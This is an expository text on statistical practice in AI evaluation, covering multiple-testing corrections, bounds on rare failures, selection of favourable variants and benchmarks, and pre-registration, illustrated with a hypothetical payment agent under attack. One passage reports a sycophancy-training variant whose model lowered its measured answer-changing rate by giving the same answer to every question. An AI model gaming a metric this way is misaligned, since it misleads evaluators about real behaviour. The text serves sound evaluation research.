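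The choice of which comparisons to correct for can change the conclusion. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on a benchmark of 12,032 questions. Kotawala calls a pair of models resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. For the models ranked fifth and sixth, this takes 5,786 questions without correction. Correcting for the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking raises the number to about 9,600, so the pair is still resolved. Correcting for all 45 possible pairs raises it to about 12,400, slightly more than the benchmark has, so the pair is no longer resolved. Kotawala specified both sets of comparisons before looking at the p-values, which prevents a researcher from choosing the set that gives the better result.

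With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a larger family of tests can make a weak result easier to accept. Suppose the smallest p-value among ten tests is 0.02, which is above its threshold of 0.005. If the researcher adds 40 tests of obvious effects with tiny p-values, the same result ranks 41st out of 50. Its threshold becomes 0.041, so the result is now significant.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) studied a way to train models not to change their answers to agree with the user. They treated all 166 of their tests as one family when correcting for multiple testing. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 77 tests were significant. The p-value cut-off was about 0.023, compared with 0.0003 under Bonferroni. They argue that the family should include every test a paper reports because the false discovery rate describes all of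 them. This prevents them from grouping tests in ways that favour certain results, but the many strong effects also make the cut-off more lenient for weak ones.

One of the 77 shows a problem that no correction can detect. A training variant reduced the measured rate at which the model changed its answers under pressure by 24 percentage points, because the model had started giving the same answer to every question. Its accuracy fell by 25 points.

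### Does exploratory work need correction?

Researchers disagree about whether to correct for multiple testing in exploratory analyses, which they choose after seeing the data. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued against it in 1990. He said that correction guards against the possibility that every observed pattern is due to chance, which researchers seldom believe, and that it makes them miss real effects. Thomas Perneger added in 1998 that correction makes the meaning of a result depend on how many other tests the researcher ran.

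The argument for correction is that most leads on a long list can be false, as in the vendor's study when power is 13%. Many researchers compromise by controlling the false discovery rate. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes this as common in exploratory work with many variables, where a family-wise correction would leave too little power.

How strictly to correct for multiple tests should depend on what happens after a false positive. If an uncorrected test wrongly suggests that a new version leaks account details more often, the vendor loses a few days checking. Missing a real leak could do far more damage, so a lenient threshold makes sense when looking for harm. A claim that a component makes the agent safer needs stronger evidence, because the company may rely on the claim without checking it again.

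Retesting the leads on new prompts settles much of the dispute. At 80% power, the vendor's 120 uncorrected tests produce about 15 leads, of which 5.4 are false. If the vendor retests only those leads, at the 5% level and the same power, about 7.7 real effects and 0.3 false ones remain. The false share falls from 36% to about 3%, and the vendor keeps far more real effects than it would by applying Bonferroni to the original 120 tests.

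### What correction costs when failures are rare

When two versions have the same number of attempts, a split of six failures to none is enough to be significant in a single two-sided test. With 20 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. The p-value for a split of k to none is 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 0.0039 for nine failures and 0.00195 for ten, so the vendor needs ten to none. With 120 comparisons, it needs 13 to none. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raises the number of failures needed by only about one.

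If the new version never fails, then to have an 80% chance of seeing at least ten failures from the old one, the testers need enough attempts to expect about 12.5. For a single comparison, they needed to expect only 7.9 failures. If the old version fails 0.1% of the time, that means about 12,500 attempts on each version instead of 7,900. Correcting for 120 comparisons takes about 15,900 attempts on each version, about twice as many as for one comparison.

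Kotawala found that correcting for multiple testing also requires more questions when outcomes are more common. For 40 comparisons among five models on four tasks from a public leaderboard, the Bonferroni correction raised the critical value from 1.960 to 3.227 standard errors, which multiplied the number of questions needed by 2.11. The number of unresolved pairs rose from 11 to 14. Every pair with a gap of at most two percentage points was unresolved even before correction, so small gaps were a bigger problem than multiple testing.

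When failures are rare, an exact test also produces fewer false positives than its 5% level suggests. If two equally safe versions each fail about three times on average, many comparisons will have fewer than six failures in total, which is too few for a significant result even if all of them come from one version. The actual false positive rate is about 1.2%, so 120 such comparisons would produce about 1.5 false positives instead of six.

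The biostatistician Robert Tarone showed in 1990 how to use this fact to make a correction less strict. Suppose only five of the 20 comparisons have eight or more failures in total. The other 15 can't produce a false positive at the 0.01 level, because even a complete split of seven failures has a p-value above 0.01. The vendor can therefore divide 5% by five instead of 20, and a split of eight to none is enough. The vendor must decide which comparisons to leave out by looking only at the total number of failures in each, not at which version they came from.

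### Bounding 20 kinds of failure at once

Testers may look for many kinds of failure in the same attempts. The payment agent could, for example, pay the wrong account, pay the right account twice, or reveal a customer's details. If one kind never occurs in n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3.0/n. For 20 bounds to all hold with 95% confidence, each can have only a 0.25% risk of being wrong. Since −ln 0.0025 is 5.99, each bound becomes about 6.0/n, and showing that each rate is below a limit p0 takes about 6.0/p0 attempts instead of 3.0/p0. For a limit of 1%, that is 597 attempts instead of 299.

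If no failures of any kind occur, the testers don't need this correction. They can count all 20 kinds as one, and the upper bound of 3.0/n on the total rate also applies to each kind. The correction matters when some kinds of failure have occurred and the testers want to claim that the others are rare.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study this problem in general. They want an upper bound on the largest probability among all the categories that a sample has missed. With M possible categories and a permitted error of α, the Bonferroni bound is

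ln(M/α)/n

It grows slowly with M. At 95% confidence, it is 9.9/n for 1,000 kinds of failure and 16.8/n for a million.

Colombi and colleagues warn that counting only the kinds of failure that didn't occur makes the bound too low. Suppose all 20 kinds have a rate just above 3.0/n, so that each has about a 5% chance of never occurring. In 38% of tests, exactly one kind will be missing. Testers who correct for only that one will report a bound of 3.0/n, which is below that kind's true rate. They would be wrong far more than 5% of the time because they chose which kind to make a claim about after seeing the data.

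People who test AI systems usually can't list every possible kind of failure. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of categories is unlimited, no bound that depends only on n and the confidence level is always valid. For example, if there were 100,000 kinds of failure and each occurred independently in 1% of attempts, about four would still not have appeared after 1,000 attempts.

Such an agent would also show about 1,000 kinds of failure in every attempt, which testers would notice. Colombi and colleagues construct a bound that does work by using the average number of failures per attempt, which estimates the sum of the rates of all kinds. If that sum is 1%, no more than 20 kinds can each have a rate above 0.05%, however many kinds exist. If testers see 100 failures of various kinds in 10,000 attempts, the upper bound on the rate of any kind they haven't seen is about 0.064%,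 only slightly higher than the 0.060% for a fixed list of 20 kinds.

This bound applies to each unseen kind separately. Many unseen kinds together could be much more common, and the calculation doesn't measure how much harm any of them would do. The bound is also guaranteed only if testers fix the number of attempts in advance, so those who stop as soon as it looks low enough need a sequential method.

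### Ablations with one training run

Retraining a model for an ablation adds another source of chance. Two runs of the same recipe start from different random numbers and see the data in a different order, so they can produce models with different failure rates. As with Singh's compressed models, a difference between one model trained with a component and one trained without it may come from the runs rather than the component.

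Suppose repeated runs of one recipe produce agents whose true failure rates average 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The vendor trains one agent with a component that has no effect and one without it. With 1,000 attempts on each agent, an ordinary test at the 5% level will find a significant difference about 16% of the time. With 100,000 attempts on each, this rises to about 84%, because the test can now detect the chance difference between the two agents' true failure rates. A Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons would reduce this only to about 71%.

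To test the component, the vendor has to train several agents with it and several without it, and treat each training run as one observation. Suppose it ranks the agents by failure rate, and every agent with the component fails less often than every agent without it. With three runs each way, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, so no result can be significant at the 0.05 level. With four it is 2/70, or 0.029, and with five it is 2/252, or 0.0079. Five runs each way is therefore the fewest that can meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083 for six ablations. The six ablations can share five full versions, but the vendor still has to train 35 agents for each language model.

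Many studies use one run because of that cost. Mytsyk and colleagues trained each configuration once, with the same seed, for a total of 26 runs. Their reward had one part for the model's answers and another for its predictions of how often each answer would occur. They expected the prediction part to do little by itself, but it reduced the rate of changed answers nearly as much as the full reward, and they couldn't explain why. The prediction part alone also helped in a run on a second dataset, so the first result is less likely to be luck. The ranking of the reward variants is much less certain, because it depends on one run of each variant per dataset and, on the main dataset, a test of 100 questions.

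### Choosing the best variant on the test that reports its score

Suppose the vendor makes 20 variants of the payment agent, tests each one 1,000 times, and releases the one with the fewest failures. If all 20 have a true failure rate of 1%, each will fail ten times on average, but the lowest count among them will average about 4.6. The vendor will report a failure rate of about 0.5%, half the true rate.

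The company's limit of 1% gives little protection here. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 3% chance of passing by failing at most four times in 1,000 attempts, but the chance that at least one of 20 such agents passes is 44%. To pass under a Bonferroni correction, the best of the 20 could fail at most once, because two failures give a p-value of 0.0027, just above the threshold of 0.0025.

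A developer can also select a favourable benchmark. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared safety rankings on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement (Kendall's W was 0.10, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If four models are equally safe and five benchmarks rank them at random, each model has a 76% chance of coming first on at least one.

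Mytsyk and colleagues split 1,000 questions into 800 for training, 100 for choosing which saved version of a model to keep, and 100 for the final test, so that they wouldn't select on their test results. For one model, their selection rule picked a version that gave the same answer with and without pressure from the user, so they chose an earlier version by hand after looking at its accuracy on the selection questions. Choosing by hand gave that model an advantage that a fixed rule wouldn't have, but they didn't use the test questions to choose.

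A selection set of 100 questions is too small for rare failures. If the 20 agents had true failure rates between 0.5% and 1%, most would fail once or not at all in 100 attempts, and the vendor would be choosing almost at random. The vendor can use the original 1,000 attempts by each agent for selection, then test the chosen agent on new prompts. That test needs no correction for the 20 agents compared, because the vendor chose one before seeing the new results.

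## What does pre-registration fix in advance, and why?

To correct for multiple testing, researchers need to know the number of tests. The vendor of the payment agent can divide its 5% significance threshold by 120 because it planned 120 comparisons, but it can't correct for analyses it tried and forgot, or for those it would have tried if the first results had been disappointing. Pre-registration addresses these uncounted choices by having researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, outcomes and analysis before they collect the data, so readers can compare the plan with the report.

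### One set of attacks, six results

Suppose the vendor attacks its agent 1,000 times. In three attacks, money reaches an unauthorised account. In four more, the agent sends the payment but the bank rejects it. In another five, the agent drafts the payment and asks a person to approve it. The vendor has to decide which of these twelve attacks count as failures, and whether to keep the 60 attacks in which the test software logged an error. Four of those 60 are among the twelve.

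The table gives the failures under each choice, with the p-value for a test of whether the failure rate is below the company's limit of 1%.

| What counts as a failure | All attempts | Without the 60 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Money reaches the account | 3 in 1,000 (p = 0.010) | 2 in 940 (p = 0.004) |
| The agent sends the payment | 7 in 1,000 (p = 0.22) | 4 in 940 (p = 0.042) |
| The agent sends or drafts the payment | 12 in 1,000 (p = 0.79) | 8 in 940 (p = 0.40) |

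The agent passes in three of the six analyses, and the vendor could defend any of them. If the vendor reports only "four failures in 940 valid attempts", readers will see one significant test. They can't correct for the other five because they don't know about them.

The vendor also chooses the prompt wording, the grader and the stopping point. If each of these, along with the failure definition and the exclusion rule, has three options, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible analyses.

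This flexibility can mislead a vendor even if it runs only one analysis. Suppose it looks at the seven payments the agent sent, notices that three happened during software errors, and decides that such attempts are invalid. If the errors had all occurred during attacks the agent resisted, the vendor probably wouldn't have looked for them. The p-value of 0.042 is calculated as if the vendor would have excluded those attempts whatever the results.

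The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths". *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 sources of such flexibility in AI research. Some, such as how many times to retry a failed response and how many tokens the model may use, have no close equivalent in studies of people.

### What a change of model or prompt can do

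Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example by political position, and then test hypotheses on the labels. Safety testers similarly use AI graders to label responses as harmful or harmless. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt affects the conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, collected 13 million labels, and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses.

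A researcher could nearly always get the result they wanted by choosing which model and prompt to use. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result. For 98.1% of the real effects, at least one combination failed to detect the effect, and for 68.3%, at least one gave a significant result in the wrong direction.

Multiple testing alone could explain much of the first figure. Combining 18 models with three prompts each gives 54 tests, which, if independent, would produce at least one false positive 94% of the time. More worryingly, researchers would often go wrong without trying to. A single reasonable choice of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have lower error rates.

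Some of the conclusions counted as errors may be correct. Baumann and colleagues treat a hypothesis as having no effect if human labels give a p-value above 0.05, but a real effect can also give a p-value above 0.05 when there are few labels. This may also help explain why the error rate was highest, approaching 70%, when the p-value was near 0.05.

The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of error. Changing the prompt can still easily produce a desired result, because two prompts that are wrong equally often can be wrong on different hypotheses. A researcher therefore gains a great deal by choosing the prompt after seeing the results, but nothing by choosing it beforehand.

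### Private variants and reused test sets

Developers can also leave whole models out of the results they report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, and found that a few companies could test several variants privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score among them will on average be about two standard errors above their true score. New votes on the published model would remove this advantage if the leaderboard didn't combine them with the old ones. Readers who see one score and don't know about the other 26 can't tell how much of that score is luck.

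Two studies from 2019 found evidence that repeated testing does less harm than this suggests. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. The team attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to repeated use of the old ones. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site where entrants submit predictions many times, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

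These studies show that people can reuse a large, fixed test many times without making its rankings useless. But the organisers had already fixed the images, the correct answers and the scoring rule, so no entrant could redefine an error or drop awkward images. Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents lack this protection, because researchers write their own prompts and scoring rules and can try another version in seconds for pennies.

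Errors in image recognition were also common. If a model misclassifies a quarter of 50,000 images, the standard error of its score is only about 0.2 percentage points, so picking the highest-scoring of 20 equally accurate models inflates the score by less than half a point. The best-scoring of 20 equally reliable payment agents, by contrast, appeared to fail half as often as it really did.

### Reporting every defensible analysis

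Researchers who can't justify one analysis over the others can report them all. In a specification curve analysis, they list every combination of choices they consider defensible, run each one, and plot the results from smallest to largest. Marks below the plot show which choices produced each result. For the payment agent, the curve would have six points and would show that the verdict depends mainly on whether a rejected payment counts as a failure.

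Vaccaro used this method to study anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor sizes, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. On the anchoring index, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or estimates that moved away from the anchor.

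Arbitrary choices explain only part of that range's width. Models may differ in how strongly they anchor, and an anchor may have less effect when the question is about a familiar quantity. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor. The experiment shows how a claim that an effect holds "across three models" can mislead if the researcher picked the three from nine.

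The points on a specification curve aren't independent, because the analyses reuse the same data. Three passes out of six don't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of being safe. Researchers can also leave inconvenient specifications off the list, so they need to register the list and a rule for combining the results. For example, the company might require the agent to pass under the strictest definition, or under all six.

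### One primary outcome

The primary outcome is the one result, named in advance, on which a study's main claim rests. If the vendor names one of its 120 ablation comparisons as primary, the chance of a false positive in its main claim is 5% without any correction. When failures are rare, the vendor then needs only about half as many attempts as it would if it corrected for all 120 comparisons. It can still run the other 119, but it can't replace the primary outcome with whichever comparison came out best.

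The primary outcome should be the one the company will base its decision on, even if another is easier to measure. It should be paired with a measure of how often the agent completes valid payments, because an agent that refuses every payment never pays the wrong account. *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned registered trial that faces a similar problem. The trial will test whether AI feedback helps 50 students find major issues without making them raise more false concerns.

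The simpler of two ways to handle secondary outcomes is to test them in a registered order, each at the 5% level, and stop at the first that isn't significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, because the first outcome with no real effect has at most a 5% chance of being significant, and testing stops if it isn't.

The other way is to test the primary outcome first and, if it succeeds, apply a correction such as Holm's to all the secondary ones. Suppose the payment agent passes its primary test, and its three secondary outcomes have these p-values:

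| Secondary outcome, in registered order | p-value | Fixed order | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes more than 95% of ordinary payments | 0.03 | significant | not |
| Pays the right account twice in fewer than 1% of attempts | 0.08 | not | not |
| Reveals a customer's details in fewer than 1% of attempts | 0.001 | not tested | significant |

Each method yields one secondary result, but not the same one. A fixed order works well when researchers know which outcomes matter most and expect those to succeed, but it can stop them from claiming even a result with a p-value of 0.001. Both methods are valid, but a vendor that chose between them after seeing the p-values could pick the claim it preferred.

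Vaccaro notes that instead of relying on p-values, researchers can register the quantity they will estimate, the interval they will report, or the threshold at which they will act.

### Registries, registered reports and time stamps

The most common form of pre-registration is an entry in a public registry, which stores a dated copy of the plan that the researchers can't change. ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, holds more than half a million entries for medical studies. Social scientists often use OSF Registries, which has more than 100,000 public entries, or AsPredicted, which has a short form. These sites record when researchers submitted a plan, but not whether the plan is any good. A vendor could register that it will "test the agent's safety" and still be free to decide nearly everything about the test and its analysis later.

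In a registered report, a journal sends the plan to reviewers before the researchers collect data. If the reviewers approve it, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Reviewers can reject a vaguely defined outcome or ask for more attempts, and the researchers have less reason to prefer a positive result. The drawback for AI testing is that review can take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

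Testers can also save the plan in a code repository, which records the date of every change. But in Git, the most widely used system, those dates come from the author's own computer, and the repository's owner can rewrite its history. An independent time stamp solves this problem. Testers compute a hash of the plan, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, and an outside service signs the hash with the date. The plan itself can stay secret until the test is over, which is useful when the vendor mustn't see the attacks beforehand.

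Manifund's *PRML*, a funding appeal for one such tool, describes a file with nine fields, including the metric, dataset and threshold. The developer claims only that the tool proves the threshold was set before the result, not that the result is correct. A time-stamped hash can't prove that the vendor made only one plan. The vendor could hash 20 plans with different failure definitions, run the test, and reveal only the plan that passed. Registries that let researchers keep entries private have the same weakness, so readers need to know how many plans a vendor has registered for the same test.

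Readers also need to know when the researchers obtained the data. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic AI evaluations, reports that its OSF plan was dated before the manuscript was posted. This shows that the plan came before publication, but not before the data.

Registering a plan before collecting the reported data may not prevent p-hacking when collecting data takes little time or money. A researcher can try several versions of an experiment, register the one that worked, and run it again. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their procedure on existing models, register it, and run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. This prevents them from tuning the procedure to the model used in the confirmatory test.

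The researchers must define "eligible" precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark score and the share of unusable outputs. The plan also needs a rule for when a company launches a new family.

This protocol suits claims about language models in general. The company buying a payment agent wants to know about that particular agent, so it can't wait and test the next one. It can instead apply the same principle to the attacks, by having somebody write them after the vendor has registered the plan and stopped changing the agent.

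### A registration for the payment agent

The following plan is for a test of whether the agent's failure rate under attack is below 1%.

| Item | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| System | An attached file gives the exact model version, instructions, tools and settings. The vendor will not change them during the test. |
| Work so far | The vendor made 150 pilot attacks and tried three wordings of the agent's instructions. None of these attacks will count. |
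| Failure definition | The agent sends a payment to an account that is not on the approved list, whether or not the bank completes it. |
| Attempt unit | One attempt is one attack scenario, from the first message until the agent finishes or 50 messages have passed. Each scenario runs once. |
| Prompt source | After the registration date, an outside firm will write 1,100 scenarios from a description of the attackers the company expects. No two will share a template, and the vendor will not see them. |
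| Number of attempts (n) | 1,000 valid attempts. |
| Exclusions | An attempt is void only if the payment simulator was offline before the agent acted. A script will decide this from the simulator's log, and the next unused scenario will replace the attempt. If more than 100 are void, the test is incomplete. |
| Grader and review | A script will compare every payment with the approved list. Two people will check each flagged attempt and 200 random unflagged ones, and a third will settle disagreements. If the script missed a failure in that sample, people will check all 1,000 attempts. |
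| Allowed failures and decision | The agent passes with four failures or fewer. The company will not deploy it after five or more. |
| Stopping rule | Testing ends after 1,000 valid attempts or at the fifth failure. |
| Family of tests | There is one primary test. If the agent passes, the testers will test the three secondary outcomes in the registered order, each at the 5% level. |
| Later versions | Each new version needs a new registration and new scenarios, and may fail one time fewer than the version before. |
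| Exploratory | Results by type of attack, comparisons with other agents, and results under any other definition of failure. |

Before the test is run, the vendor can calculate how likely an agent with a given failure rate is to pass. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, for example, has only a 44% chance of passing, so a vendor that expects a rate near that should register a larger test.

Under this plan, all seven payments the agent sent in the earlier example would count as failures unless the simulator was offline, and the agent wouldn't pass. The vendor might object that the bank stopped four of them, but it could have made that argument before the test, when nobody knew which definition would favour the agent.

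Stopping at the fifth failure doesn't change the verdict, because the agent can no longer pass. But it biases the estimated failure rate upwards, since a test stopped this way always ends on a failure. If the fifth failure comes at attempt 401, the estimate is five in 401, or about 1.25%. Leaving out the final attempt corrects the bias and gives four in 400, or 1%.

The rule for later versions limits the benefit of trying again. The first version is allowed four failures and the fifth is allowed none. If every version fails 1% of the time, the chance of passing is 2.9% for the first, 1.0% for the second and 0.3% for the third, and the total risk of a wrong pass across all five is only 4.2%. After the fifth version, the vendor needs a longer test.

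The exploratory results may be the most useful part of the report for the vendor. If three of four failures involve forged invoices, the vendor should investigate. But it can't claim that the agent is safe against everything except forged invoices, because it chose that category after seeing the failures. To make that claim, it has to register a second test.

Testers may discover halfway through that their plan contains an error and that following it exactly would give a worse answer. They can change the plan as long as they report the change, the reason for it and, where possible, the result under the original plan. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of evaluation methods, logged 147 amendments and halted four defective runs. So many changes leave testers a lot of flexibility, but readers can use the log to judge which ones could have affected the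 result.

### Proposals for AI evaluation

Machine-learning researchers often have good reasons not to fix everything in advance. Jake Hofman and colleagues proposed a two-part pre-registration for predictive modelling, where researchers want accurate predictions and don't much mind which kind of model produces them. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post by one of the proposers, explains that choosing the type of model beforehand can be needlessly restrictive. Researchers therefore complete the first part before training and the second after training but before they look at the test data. A vendor could likewise develop its agent freely until it registers the final test.

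*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for AI evaluations of any kind. Evaluators define their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, then register the plan before doing anything else. They may return to an earlier stage, but they have to document what they changed and why. Carro and colleagues designed the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams that lack an established procedure. They criticize the largest developers for disclosing very little in recent system cards about why they chose the reported benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out. Registration would reveal omitted benchmarks only if developers had to list every benchmark they planned to run.

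Kaur focuses on tests for harmful behaviour and proposes that developers register the categories of harm, the failure rates they want to be able to detect, how they will sample prompts, and their decision criteria. Registering the detectable rate is especially useful for rare failures. If a developer registers a target of one in 10,000 and plans 520 prompts, the plan shows before testing that the sample is too small, so the developer can't later present a clean result as evidence about failures that rare. Kaur asks for registration before the deployment decision, but developers may already have run the tests by then, so they should register the plan before the first test run.

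The US government has moved in the same direction, though less firmly. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, quotes the draft's warning that the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, which can change the results. Manifund reports that the draft also compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration.

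Readers often can't check the criteria from published reports. Manifund describes a review of 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. Readers could work out the decision rule in only three. The reviewer developed the time-stamping tool and so has an interest in finding a gap. One assurance firm replied that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. Such a plan may well bind the firm, but outsiders can't verify that unless the firm publishes the plan or a time-stamped hash of it.

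Another proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), combines scattered information about benchmarks and results into one record. Its reporting framework includes pre-registration of the design, but the working platform collects only what is likely to appear in published documents. Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a test to separate registration systems.

### Is registration worthwhile when experiments are cheap?

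The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that registration makes little sense for experiments on language models, because when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to register, because it also lets researchers try many versions and report the one that worked.

Replication exposes a lucky result if the second team uses new prompts. But a team that reruns the published code on the published prompts will probably get the same result, because the original researchers chose that combination of code and prompts for the result it gave. Publishing the code doesn't reveal the versions they discarded.

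Horton's argument is even weaker for rare failures, because they are expensive to test for. A sceptic who wanted to check a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 would need about 30,000 failure-free attempts, as well as new attack scenarios and people to review the flagged results. Few customers could do that, so most will have to rely on the developer's own test.

Registration can't stop a determined cheat from exploring in secret and then registering the version that worked. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried, and confirm that they haven't begun collecting data. A dishonest researcher could lie about both, but a colleague or a server log could expose such specific false statements. For the payment agent, the outside firm is a stronger safeguard because the vendor can't rehearse on attacks that nobody has written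 yet.

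## Does pre-registration work, and what have registered AI evaluations shown?

Medicine has the longest record of pre-registration, because leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials since 2005. Psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s. In both fields, some comparisons have found far fewer positive results among registered studies, but registration is only one possible reason for the difference.

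### The record in medicine and psychology

In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. The exact 95% intervals are 37% to 75% and 1% to 26%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Only the later trials had been registered. Twelve of them found a benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, which the researchers who ran them might have presented as the main result if they hadn't already named a different one.

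Other things changed around 2000 too. Patients in the comparison groups were getting better routine care, which left less room for a new drug to help, and the easiest improvements may already have been found in earlier trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, since the share of placebo-controlled trials hardly changed and industry funding wasn't related to the chance of a positive result. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes at the same time.

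Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports from the same period. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to guess right almost every time and run studies with very high power, and most psychology studies have much lower power.

This comparison is imperfect because researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, and many of the 71 were attempts to replicate earlier findings. A registered report also combines two remedies, since the journal both holds researchers to a plan and promises to publish negative results. Ordinary pre-registration carries no such promise. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 matched unregistered ones. The pre-registered studies did not have a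 lower share of positive results, although they had larger samples. A dated plan may therefore have much less effect when no journal enforces it.

Studies of outcome switching give similar results. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) found 147 medical trials with an adequate registration, and in 46 of them (31%) the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. They could judge the effect of the change in 23 of those 46 trials, and in 19 it favoured a significant result. Ben Goldacre and colleagues later checked 67 trials in five leading journals and sent correction letters about 58 of them. The journals published 23 of the letters. Registration let outsiders detect the switches, but it didn't stop researchers from switching outcomes or ensure that editors noticed.

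### Do safety scores survive a change of software?

Too few AI evaluations have been registered so far for comparisons like these, but individual studies show what a plan can and can't do. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered a test of whether a model's safety scores change when it works inside a scaffold, the software that divides up its task, gives it tools or checks its answers.

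Gringras put 2,617 questions to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model could alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first copy could then revise. The map-reduce scaffold split the question into parts, had the model answer each separately, and combined the answers. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinions to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

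This produced 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696, mostly because an older version of Gemini had answered the sycophancy questions by mistake, and analysed the other 60,112.

| Method | Safe responses | Difference from direct requests | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | – | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 |
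| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 |

The plan set an equivalence margin of two percentage points. For ReAct, the 90% interval runs from −1.19 to −0.30. The difference between the two methods is statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, but they still count as equivalent because it lies inside the margin. ReAct probably lowers the average score, but by less than Gringras had decided would matter. The same is true of the multi-agent scaffold. If Gringras had chosen the margin afterwards, readers might have suspected that it was set to fit the result.

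Neither of these small differences remains significant without the results from Claude Opus 4.6, which Gringras had also used to build most of the testing software. Map-reduce still lowers the score by 5.6 points.

Equivalence on average can also hide large differences. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the two-point margin. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average score by 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. The average would therefore be of little use to a company that uses one of these models.

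Gringras had also registered a prediction for each benchmark, and only one of the four held up. As predicted, the multi-agent scaffold reduced sycophancy, by 2.1 points. Gringras predicted that scaffolds would make no difference on the misconceptions benchmark, but map-reduce lowered the score by 19.3 points. Without the registration, Gringras could easily have presented this drop as the expected result.

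### A scoring rule that created findings

Under the registered plan, a language model would judge whether each response to the refusal benchmark was a refusal. An earlier version of the paper instead used a keyword-search program. The program's labels agreed poorly with the language model's (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Gringras later returned to the registered method and compared five exploratory findings as scored by the keyword program and by the judge. The keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. One measure for DeepSeek V3.2 fell 14.2 points by keywords but rose 3.6 by the judge, and an estimated rate of information leakage was 39.3% by keywords but 4.4% by the judge. Only the finding about unnecessary refusals was much the same, with a fall of 15.3 points by keywords and 13.7 by the judge.

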